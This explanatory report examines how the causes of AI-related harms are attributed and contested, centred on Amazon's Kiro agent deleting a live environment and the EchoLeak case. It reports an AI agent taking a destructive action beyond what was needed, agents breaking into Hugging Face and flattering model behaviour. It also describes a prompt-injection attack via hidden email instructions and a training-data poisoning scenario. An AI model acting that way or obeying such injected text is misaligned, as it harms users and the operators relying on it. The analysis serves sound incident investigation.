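# When the cause of an AI-related harm is politically contested

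## What an AI incident is and who decides what caused it

An algorithm that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made significantly more errors in use than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which shifted responsibility from the product to the hospitals' set-up. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives this as one of several cases in which a company responded to an AI harm by blaming someone else.

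People disagree about the cause of many harms that involve AI. Some say the system failed, others say a person misused it or an organisation set it up badly, and others say the AI had nothing to do with it. The answer affects who pays compensation and which products stay on sale. When it can also affect whether a law passes or a minister keeps their job, people who have never seen the evidence begin to hold firm views about the cause.

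### Incidents and attributions

An AI incident is an event in which people link the use or behaviour of an AI system to a harm, whether or not anyone has shown that the system caused it. Most official definitions, by contrast, require a causal link. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes misuse, so an event can still count if a criminal was involved. But a company that denies its AI played any part is also denying that there was an AI incident. The European Union's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" in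 its definition of a "serious incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

The AI Incident Database, a public archive modelled on the accident records of the transport sector, has a looser rule. Its editors record an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns editors that "implicated" does not mean the AI was solely responsible or that anyone has proved a defect. Even so, the editors have to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, for instance, they leave the event out. This is sensible for an archive of AI harms, but it means that somebody judges the cause before the event is recorded, and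 a contested event can be excluded at that step. The broad definition includes such events, along with some where the AI turns out to have made no difference.

An attribution is a claim about what caused an incident. Four of them cover most of what people say in these disputes.

- Model fault: the AI system's own behaviour, as trained or designed, caused the harm. Google more or less accepted this attribution when it acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical images, racially diverse Nazis among them.
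- User misuse: a person used the system against its rules or purpose and so caused the harm. Fraudsters who took $25.6 million with the help of general-purpose AI, a case that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions, fit here.
- Deployment fault: an organisation installed, configured or supervised the system badly, for example by giving it permissions that were too broad. The sepsis developer's reply was a polite version of this.
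- Unrelated cause: the harm would have happened without the AI system. The leak through ordinary access controls is an example.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same event. Suppose an attacker talks a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of someone's account. The attacker misused the chatbot, the chatbot complied when it should have refused, and the company had given it the power to transfer accounts.

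### The organisation in the middle

Public arguments often assume that the AI caused the harm, a person misused it, or the AI's presence was a coincidence. This leaves out the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to work. Deployers choose the task, connect the model to other software, set its permissions and decide who checks its output. If the deployer is left out, the blame for a bad configuration falls either on an employee, as the "user", or on the developer, for a model that did what its settings allowed. Permissions were central to the argument over an Amazon outage that involved an AI coding tool.

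The OECD's reporting form includes deployment faults but classes them as human error. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) requires anyone who files a report to state how the AI system relates to the incident. One possible answer is "operator error", which covers deployment faults such as incorrect configuration, inadequate monitoring and inappropriate application. The form lists this under "human error", beside mistakes by users. A developer's use of flawed training data also counts as human error, although the result is clearly a model fault. Two honest people could therefore label the same flaw differently, and someone with a stake in the matter can pick the more convenient label. The only option for an unrelated cause is "other".

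Atherton and McGregor apply the word "deployer" to anyone who intentionally used the system, including attackers, so it covers both a hospital and a scammer. Keeping the word for organisations that install and run a system makes it possible to ask separately what the organisation did and what the individual user did.

Richards and colleagues reviewed 962 incidents in the database and found that the developer and the deployer were the same company in almost 45% of them. The database relies on news reports and a few prolific contributors, so this figure describes recorded incidents, not AI harms in general. When one company fills both roles, attributing the harm to deployment instead of the model changes what the company should fix, but not who is to blame. To avoid blame, the company has to point to a user, a supplier or chance. When two companies are involved, each can blame the other, as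 the sepsis developer did.

### Who gains from each answer

The table shows which attributions tend to suit each party, given its position. It does not measure how the parties behave.

| Party | Usually helps | Usually hurts | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | User misuse, deployment fault, unrelated cause | Model fault | A flaw in the model may be present for every customer |
| Deploying organisation | Model fault, user misuse, unrelated cause | Deployment fault | It chose the settings and the supervision |
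| User | Model fault, deployment fault | User misuse | The user may face dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Victim | Model fault, deployment fault | Unrelated cause, misuse by someone untraceable | A claim needs a defendant who can pay |
| Regulator | A fault that it had no power to prevent | A fault in something it approved or failed to inspect | The finding bears on its budget, powers and reputation |
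| Governing party | User misuse, unrelated cause | Deployment fault in a public body; model fault after it resisted new rules | Voters may hold it responsible |
| Opposition | Deployment fault in a public body; model fault after ministers resisted new rules | Unrelated cause | It needs a failure that leads back to the government |
| Campaigners for regulation | Model fault, deployment fault | Unrelated cause | Rules for companies need a company failure to prevent |
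| Campaigners against regulation | User misuse, unrelated cause | Model fault | Existing law already punishes wrongdoers |

Some evidence supports the developer and deployer rows. Richards and colleagues found that when journalists or regulators got a statement from a company, the company often blamed a third party or the user. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, said it had licensed the articles from another firm, which had assured it that humans wrote them.

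The rows for campaigners are less certain. Blaming user misuse can help a campaign for regulation when the victims have no other recourse, even though the wrongdoer is a person and the tool may have worked as designed. The strongest demand for legislation that Richards and colleagues found came after incidents in which nobody could identify a developer or a deployer. Most of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio of real people. After reports that fake nude images of female students were circulating at a New Jersey high school, parents and commentators called for stronger legal protection.

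Governments often have a direct interest in what gets blamed, because they deploy AI systems too. In 37% of the incidents where the developer and deployer were both known and were different, a government body ran the system and members of the public were harmed. A third of those cases involved the police. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, the Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition but continued to defend its benefits. Changing the procedure and keeping the tool is roughly how one would respond to a deployment fault. A finding that the model was at fault would better support someone who wanted the police to give up facial recognition altogether.

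The political scientist Deborah Stone sorts "causal stories" into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones, as the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* explains. In an accidental story nobody is to blame, while in an intentional story somebody knowingly did harm. Attributing an AI-related harm to an unrelated cause is often close to telling an accidental story, and attributing it to malicious misuse is telling an intentional story in which the culprit is outside the company. Either explanation allows the company to leave its product unchanged.

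### Three questions and the bodies that answer them

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what happened, who is liable, and what would prevent a recurrence. An example from Perset and colleagues helps separate them. A self-driving car detects a collision ahead and starts to change lanes, but the driver, who has not noticed the collision, stops the manoeuvre. They class this as user error, which may be a fair account of what happened. Whether the driver is liable depends on the law and on what a reasonable driver would have done. Even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong, the best way to prevent a recurrence may well be for it to add a display that shows drivers why the car is moving.

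Saying what happened in an AI incident requires a judgment about what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues accept that the answer may be unattainable, and argue that reporting should continue anyway, as it does in aviation and cybersecurity. Liability and prevention require different degrees of certainty. A court needs enough proof to make a particular defendant pay, while an engineer can reasonably fix a weakness that only might have contributed.

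A safety investigation aims to prevent a recurrence and is kept separate from questions of blame and liability. The usual model is air accident investigation, in which investigators reconstruct the event, look for all the conditions that contributed to it, and recommend changes, even to things that broke no rule. The separation is also practical, because a pilot or engineer who expects to end up in court has good reason to say little.

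A trial decides only whether a particular defendant owes something to a particular claimant or committed a particular crime. The parties choose which facts to dispute, so a contributing condition that nobody has sued over may never come up. If they settle, there may be no finding on cause. When a settlement includes no admission, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged.

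A regulator investigates whether somebody broke a rule it enforces. Regulators can often demand documents that a journalist would not get. They can also impose penalties, so witnesses have much the same reason to be cautious as they do in court. A regulator that approved the system has its own conduct to defend.

A company reviewing its own incident has the best access to the evidence but also the most obvious conflict of interest. The same is true of public bodies that investigate themselves, as one did after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Companies publish little of substance about incidents. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses to incidents, and found that 97% were not the official developer or deployer responses the editors had meant the tag for. In the few that were, companies said they intended to learn from the incident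 but did not state what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Most AI incidents never get a safety investigation, and the exceptions tend to come from sectors that already had investigators. After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, the public investigation reports were detailed enough for the researcher Carl Macrae to identify 24 technical, organisational and cultural sources of risk. No such reports exist for a typical incident involving a chatbot or hiring algorithm. Often nobody in particular then decides what caused the harm. Journalists report an accusation, the company replies, and an archivist records both.

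### When the dispute becomes political

Two engineers who disagree about whether a sensor or a line of code caused a crash have a technical dispute, and both would accept the same test to settle it. The sepsis argument was also commercial, since money and reputation depended on the answer. Commercial disputes can be bitter, but they involve few people or companies, who can usually agree on a financial settlement. A dispute becomes political when the answer affects the standing of officeholders or political parties, or the prospects of a law or policy. If a health minister had bought the sepsis algorithm for every public hospital a year before an election, people would have used the same error rates to judge the minister.

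In *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on the aftermath of crises, the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) describe that aftermath as a contest between "frames", in which actors compete over how bad the event was, what caused it, who is to blame and what should change. They write in *Crisis exploitation* that both governments and their critics try to escape blame and to advance the policies they already supported. The book compares 14 cases, including floods, terrorist attacks and the two Space Shuttle disasters. The leaders involved came out damaged in seven cases, escaped damage in five, and came out stronger in two, the German floods and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The cases are not a representative sample, but they show why a government would try to influence which account of the cause is accepted.

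At this point the argument spreads to the media, parliament, official inquiries and the courts, often at once, so no single settlement can end it. Attention also shifts from the cause of the harm to who knew about the danger beforehand. Boin and colleagues observe that if the accepted account is that warnings never reached the top, blame falls on people lower in the hierarchy. If leaders had the warnings and did nothing, the affair can grow into a full political crisis. For an AI system, whether someone showed a minister a test report could then matter more than anything in the model.

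People also fight over the inquiry itself. George W. Bush first tried to prevent the commission on the September 11 attacks and later used it to his own advantage. After Hurricane Katrina, a committee of the US House of Representatives found a "national failure" at every level. Boin and colleagues think this finding probably relieved any agency or official who had feared being singled out. A long list of contributing factors, the conditions that together produced an event, is therefore not necessarily neutral. It may well be the most accurate account available and still benefit whoever would have stood out in a shorter list.

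Governments can sometimes calm a dispute by referring it to an expert committee that works within one policy field. This works best when the question is how to improve a service or a set of rules. It works less well when an event makes people doubt whether a technology should be used at all, as reactor accidents did with nuclear power. Some AI incidents raise the same doubt about AI.

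## How one failure can be given several causes

In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The outage did little harm, but it is a useful example because Amazon and its critics disagree less about what happened than about which event to call the cause.

### Two accounts of the AWS outage

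The *Financial Times* broke the story in February 2026, relying on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers at AWS had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which can run commands as well as suggest code, make changes to a live system. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", which means tearing down the set-up in which the service was running and building it again. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

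Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It attributed the fault to a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a job. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, and that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence".

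Some of this dispute is about how to describe what happened. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company's statement to the trade press, which put the outage in one of two regions in mainland China. One in 39 and one in two are both correct, but they give very different impressions. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which division it happened in.

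After the December outage, AWS trained staff and required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

In its post, Amazon neither mentions nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also does not say in its statements whether the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or whether somebody had turned off the authorisation requests. The answer greatly affects how much of the decision was the engineer's.

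### Three factors that all pass the but-for test

If the *Financial Times* account of the deletion is right, a small causal model covers the main points of both stories:

outage = (agent chooses deletion) AND (permissions are broad) AND (no second person reviews)

"AND" means that the outage happens only if all three conditions hold. The but-for test is whether the harm would have occurred without a given factor. An investigator applies it by changing one condition at a time and leaving the other two alone.

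| Situation | Agent chooses deletion | Permissions are broad | No review | Outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent picks a milder repair | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The role cannot delete the environment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A colleague stops the change | Yes | Yes | No | No |

On this model, all three factors are real causes. The *Financial Times*' sources stressed the first and third, and Amazon stressed the second. Amazon's explanation is wrong only in adding "not AI". Amazon's remedy, mandatory review, addresses the third factor, which its explanation left out.

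The model is crude because it assumes that a reviewer would have spotted the danger, when a hurried one might have approved the change. It also leaves out other conditions that would pass the but-for test, such as the decision to give Kiro the job and whatever made recovery take 13 hours. The test is good at excluding factors but cannot rank those that remain. The law deals with the same problem in two stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes "causes-in-fact", the conditions that are causally relevant, from the "proximate cause" requirement, which limits how far responsibility extends.

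The first factor points to model fault and the other two to deployment fault. Amazon's phrase "user error" describes neither well. PC Gamer quotes a version of the company's statement that says "user (AWS employee) error", but a badly configured role is normally a failing of the organisation that runs the system. The engineer may have set up the role or only used it. "User error" covers both, but the mistake is clearly the engineer's only if they set up the role.

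### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon's best argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is true of access controls. A role that can delete a live environment is dangerous whoever uses it, and narrowing its permissions would protect against careless engineers and faulty scripts as well as AI agents.

The but-for test concerns what would have happened, so it is not enough that a person could have made the same error. Nobody has suggested that an engineer was about to delete the same environment by hand. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* also replied that no person had made the error, though one could have.

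Even if a human had been about to do the same thing, that would not settle the matter in Amazon's favour. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give the example of an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to do so if the assassin fails. The victim would have died either way, so the assassin's act fails the but-for test, yet everyone agrees that the assassin caused the death, not the backup who never acted.

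"Coincidence" is a better defence, at least in principle. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. Had the driver not been speeding earlier, the car would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. The speeding passes the but-for test, but we do not call it a cause, because it did not make a collision at that junction any more likely. Lipton concludes that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect. Amazon could say that Kiro's involvement, like the early speeding, was part of the history but did not make an outage any more likely.

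Whether a factor made a failure more probable depends on what it is compared with. In an example with invented figures, engineers give Kiro 10,000 repair jobs with broad permissions and no review, and it wrongly deletes a live environment in 20 of them. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| What Kiro is compared with | Wrong deletions in 10,000 jobs | Extra deletions with Kiro | Conclusion |
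| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human engineer | 5 | 15 | Giving the work to an agent quadrupled the risk |
| Another coding agent | 20 | 0 | The choice of Kiro made no difference |
| No change to the system | 0 | 20 | Every deletion came from deciding to make a change |

A critic of AI agents will use the first row, while a company defending its product against rivals will prefer the second. The third is the right comparison for someone deciding whether a repair was needed at all, although leaving a fault alone can also end in an outage. If human engineers made 40 wrong deletions instead of 5, using Kiro would halve the risk. Kiro's choice would still pass the but-for test in the December outage, so an agent can cause a particular failure and still be the safer option overall. (Whether rates like these can show what caused one particular harm is a separate problem, and courts have to face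 it.)

Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require the number of jobs done with and without AI tools and the number of each that went wrong, which Amazon's public statements do not include. Even if agents and engineers both make 5 wrong deletions in 10,000 jobs, there will be five times as many outages if agents allow the same staff to make five times as many changes. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro, so the volume of agents' work may matter more than their error rate.

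The factors also interact. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten wrong deletions. In the first comparison, review would prevent 18 of Kiro's 20 deletions and 4.5 of the engineers' 5. The same gap in access controls is therefore a much bigger problem for a company that uses agents, even though the gap has nothing to do with AI.

### Why people pick one factor as "the" cause

When an arsonist burns down a house, we blame the arsonist and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain this kind of choice in *Causation in the Law*. In Lipton's summary, they held that people pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes and treat the rest as background. What counts as abnormal depends on the setting, so oxygen is background in a house but could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory designed to keep it out.

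Experiments support the part about abnormality. Hitchcock and Knobe describe one in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one pen, and later there are none left to take down an important message. People rated how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

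To test whether people were just blaming the rule-breaker, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 participants that included cases with nobody to blame. In one, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, though only the black wire is supposed to. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. In another, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist properly approves it too, and the patient recovers. People were more inclined to credit the doctor's decision with the recovery. Hitchcock and Knobe think it is useful to single out whatever departed from the norm, because correcting it is usually the best way to stop a problem from recurring.

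This suggests that each side in the dispute over the outage chose its cause by choosing a norm. Amazon said that the permissions were broader "than expected", which makes them the abnormal factor, like the red wire. The *Financial Times*' sources compared the missing approval with what AWS normally required. People who find it strange for software to demolish a live system will pick the agent. As agents become routine, people may come to see their decisions as a background condition, like the oxygen, and increasingly blame the permissions or the person. This is a guess, because none of the experiments involved AI agents, but if it is right, the accepted cause of the same type of outage could change within a few years with no change in the engineering.

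Lipton thinks abnormality is only part of the explanation. He argues that people who ask why something happened usually have a contrast in mind. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant attributes a famine in India to drought, while a world food authority attributes it to the government's failure to build up reserves. In Lipton's view, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in others, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not countries with reserves.

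The AWS dispute is similar. If the role had been too broad for months, Kiro's choice can explain why the service failed on that day in December and not the day before, but the permissions cannot. The permissions and the missing review explain why this deletion went through when AWS's controls would have blocked others. A company needs both explanations to prevent outages, but one that wants to protect a product can give only the second.

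### Where an investigation stops

Investigators select causes too, partly by deciding when to stop looking. Dekker (2017), a safety researcher, writes that human error can be treated as the conclusion of an inquiry, or as a symptom of deeper trouble and therefore the place to begin. Amazon treated "user error" as a conclusion in its public reply. Investigators who began there would ask why the role was so broad, who knew, and why one person could make the change alone.

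Where an inquiry stops often depends on what the organisation can fix. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many inquiries stop at "preventable causes", those with a remedy already available. AWS could tighten a role's permissions and require a second reviewer within days. Changing how an agent chooses between drastic and cautious repairs is slower and less certain, so a hurried inquiry would probably stop at the permissions even if nobody wanted to protect Kiro.

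Investigators' methods also affect which causes they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each contained a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, called an accident model, and the paper classed all eight models as complex linear. The causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix. A security team with a checklist for access controls will find a misconfigured access role. Specialists in AI behaviour, given the same outage, would look at why the agent preferred deletion, and would probably find a cause there too.

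A second dispute at Amazon shows how much the named cause can depend on where the explanation stops. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a March 2026 *Financial Times* report that four high-severity incidents had hit the company's retail website in one week. In one of them, by Amazon's own account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

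That description holds only if the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool, for instance by reading the old wiki page directly. This is quite possible, but Amazon does not argue it in its statement. An account can also reach "unrelated" by starting when the engineer acted, after the tool's advice had already influenced the decision. According to CNBC reporting repeated by Fortune (2026), internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, so the deletion may have corrected a mistake, but it may also have removed a true statement that was awkward for the company.

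### Replacing the list of causes with a map of controls

The main alternative to picking causes comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) mentions helping to write major accident reports, including those on the space shuttle Columbia and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People, software, rules and managers all act as controllers that are supposed to enforce constraints on the system, such as "no single action may remove a live service". An accident happens when together they fail to enforce a constraint, which can occur even if every component works as designed.

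Each controller relies on a picture of what it controls and on feedback to keep that picture accurate. Many accidents begin when the picture is wrong. Amazon said the role's permissions were broader "than expected", which means somebody believed they were narrower and nothing corrected that belief.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for using this model to investigate an accident. The analyst defines the loss and the constraint that failed, then draws the hierarchy of controllers from the equipment up to senior management, and regulators if necessary. For each controller, the analyst works out what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a gradual slide into riskier practice, and finally makes recommendations.

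For the AWS outage, a CAST analysis might look roughly like this:

- Kiro was responsible for repairing the fault without removing the service. The analyst would want to know whether it had any information that the environment was live, and whether its design gave it a reason to prefer a reversible repair.
- The engineer was responsible for supervising Kiro, and may have believed that it would ask before doing anything drastic.
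- Whoever managed access was responsible for keeping roles narrow. An agent that inherits an engineer's role can use all of its permissions far faster than the engineer would.
- Managers were responsible for matching the pace of adoption to the strength of the controls, and they had set a target for weekly use.

The analysis gives no single cause and does not need one. It also suggests remedies that an argument over whether to blame "AI" or "user error" would miss, such as giving an agent fewer permissions than the person who runs it. Some of Amazon's engineers have since taken a similar approach. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses to diagnose faults. The agent only reads information in 96.9 percent of its tool calls, and the team can require a check before the rest.

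The usual objection is that this approach leaves no one responsible. If the agent, the engineer, the access team and the managers all contributed, each can blame the others, and the company can announce that "the system" failed and promise to learn. The "national failure" finding after Hurricane Katrina suggests that this danger is real. A careful CAST report reduces it somewhat by stating what each controller was responsible for, which makes particular failures easier to see than a bare list of factors would. But the report does not rank those failures, and a court or an employer must still decide who should be held accountable.

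Like other accident models, STAMP leads analysts to find what they look for, which in this case is inadequate control. Someone must also decide where the control hierarchy ends, and a company analyzing itself may well stop just below its senior executives. STAMP still seems clearly better for preventing the next outage than arguing over which single cause is the right one, but it cannot settle a dispute over whose fault the last outage was.

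### The moral crumple zone

When a dispute over fault involves an automated system, the person nearest to it is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over what the technology did. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the crew with a confusing situation and little time, but much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

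The idea has three parts to check against the AWS case: people blame a nearby human, this protects the technology, and the human had little control.

Amazon's wording satisfies the first. The company blamed a user who was its own employee and wrote "not AI" in the same sentence. It did not name the engineer, and it also mentioned access controls, so the blame was milder and more diffuse than the blame placed on the pilots.

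There is fair evidence for the second. Amazon sells Kiro to customers as well as using it internally. Quinn (2026), a consultant who has followed AWS for years, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that he could not recall the company ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. Yet it published two such posts within three weeks when the reports involved AI. He accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. A simpler explanation for the posts is that the company thought the articles were wrong, and Amazon says the newspaper did correct some of its initial assertions about the March incidents. But wanting a correction does not explain why Amazon said "user error" rather than "our access controls failed". The company is evidently willing to blame software in some cases, since Engadget notes that it attributed a 15-hour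 AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software.

The third part is the hardest to judge. If the engineer switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation and told it to proceed, the engineer gave up real control and deserves some of the blame. If the engineer inherited a role with overly broad permissions and was following ordinary practice in a company that wanted its staff to use Kiro every week, Elish's description fits well. The public accounts are compatible with either, so the charge that Amazon used its engineer as a crumple zone is plausible but unproven.

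Peer review could create another crumple zone. A second person is a safeguard if they have time to read a proposed change and the authority to refuse it. But if agents propose more changes than colleagues can properly check, the reviewer will approve some that nobody has understood, and two employees instead of one could be blamed for the next outage.

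## What the records can show and who holds them

Amazon holds two records that could settle much of the argument over the AWS outage, but its public statements include neither. Kiro's log should show whether Kiro asked for authorisation and how the engineer replied. The access role's history should show who widened its permissions and when.

### Evidence for each attribution

An investigator with the right records could test all four attributions.

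| Attribution | A useful test | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fault | Give the model the same input without the surrounding software and see whether it makes the same error | Model version, full input, settings | Developer |
| User misuse | Read what the user asked for and whether they worked around a refusal | Prompts, replies, account history | Developer or deployer, sometimes the user |
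| Deployment fault | Repeat the task with narrower permissions or a working approval step | Permissions, configuration history, approval logs | Deploying organisation |
| Unrelated cause | Work out whether the harm would have happened with the system switched off | Records from outside the AI system, such as access logs or medical notes | Deployer, victim or a public body |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, sets out the test for model fault. An insurer might exclude losses caused by a supplier's model. To apply that exclusion, a claims adjuster could re-run the prompts on the model alone, then check the policyholder's own training data, the documents the system retrieved and the instructions given to the model. If the policyholder kept no logs, the adjuster has "little more than the policyholder's own narrative".

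The main difficulty, shown in the last column of the table, is that whoever runs a system also generates its records, so the party that a finding of fault would hurt usually holds the evidence. Trout and colleagues warn that companies worried about lawsuits may prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and may bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and expect the same with AI.

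A company may withhold records to protect customers' data or trade secrets, so withholding them does not prove that it is at fault. But a company that publicly rules out its AI as a cause is relying on those records, and it is fair to ask that someone independent see them. Companies sometimes agree to an independent review, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and some accident boards can demand access.

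### A framework for agent incidents

The most detailed list of what an investigator would need comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and users.
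- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use. A vague task, excessive permissions and a web page containing hidden commands all belong here.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

These groups do not match the four attributions neatly. A system factor could be a model fault if the training data was bad, or a deployment fault if a customer wrote a bad system prompt. The framework also has no group for unrelated causes, because it starts from an event that the agent's use helped to cause, so an investigator has to apply the but-for test separately.

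Ezell and colleagues then link the factors to three kinds of information. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning trace, which is the working text it writes before it answers or acts. System documentation and access include the model version, its settings, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself. Tool information covers what the agent could do with each tool and what errors the tools returned. Change logs are relevant only to system factors, and user prompts only to contextual ones. Reasoning traces and the agent's actions are relevant to all three groups of factors.

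Change logs can settle what caused a problem, but even a developer with every record may be unable to name a single cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. The month before, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

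### EchoLeak, step by step

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found the vulnerability and reported it to Microsoft, which then fixed it.

1. Reconstruct the event. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot's language model processes the email and reveals private information. The user does nothing, so misuse by the user is out, although the attacker plainly misuses the system.
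2. Look for contextual factors. Copilot had access to an inbox into which an outsider could put instructions. Public information says little about which emails would have worked.
3. Look for system factors. The scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the private information from going out. Its design is not public, so outsiders cannot fully determine its limits.
4. Look for cognitive errors. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway.
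5. List the records that would decide between the remaining explanations. Activity logs would contain the email, the intermediate prompts and the output. A reasoning trace could help to separate the two possible errors in step 4. Documentation of the defences before and after the repair would help to show whether Microsoft had fixed the cause or only blocked one route.

The public evidence establishes the attacker's misuse and a weakness in the scaffolding, but not how far the model was at fault. If different companies had supplied the model and the scaffolding, they could still be disputing that. A reasoning trace might not settle the dispute, because the text a model writes does not always accurately describe how it reached its output.

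### Full, partial and no access

How much an investigator can establish depends heavily on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant supplied by another company. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties then investigate the incident.

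| Investigator | What it can examine | What it finds | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider, with full ("white-box") access | The model's internals and training data | A link between the steering and poisoned training examples | High |
| Advisory firm, with partial ("grey-box") access | Logs, prompts, stored documents, tool calls | A suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
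| Regulator, with no ("black-box") access | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | A harmful pattern, reproduced in a substitute model, that could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

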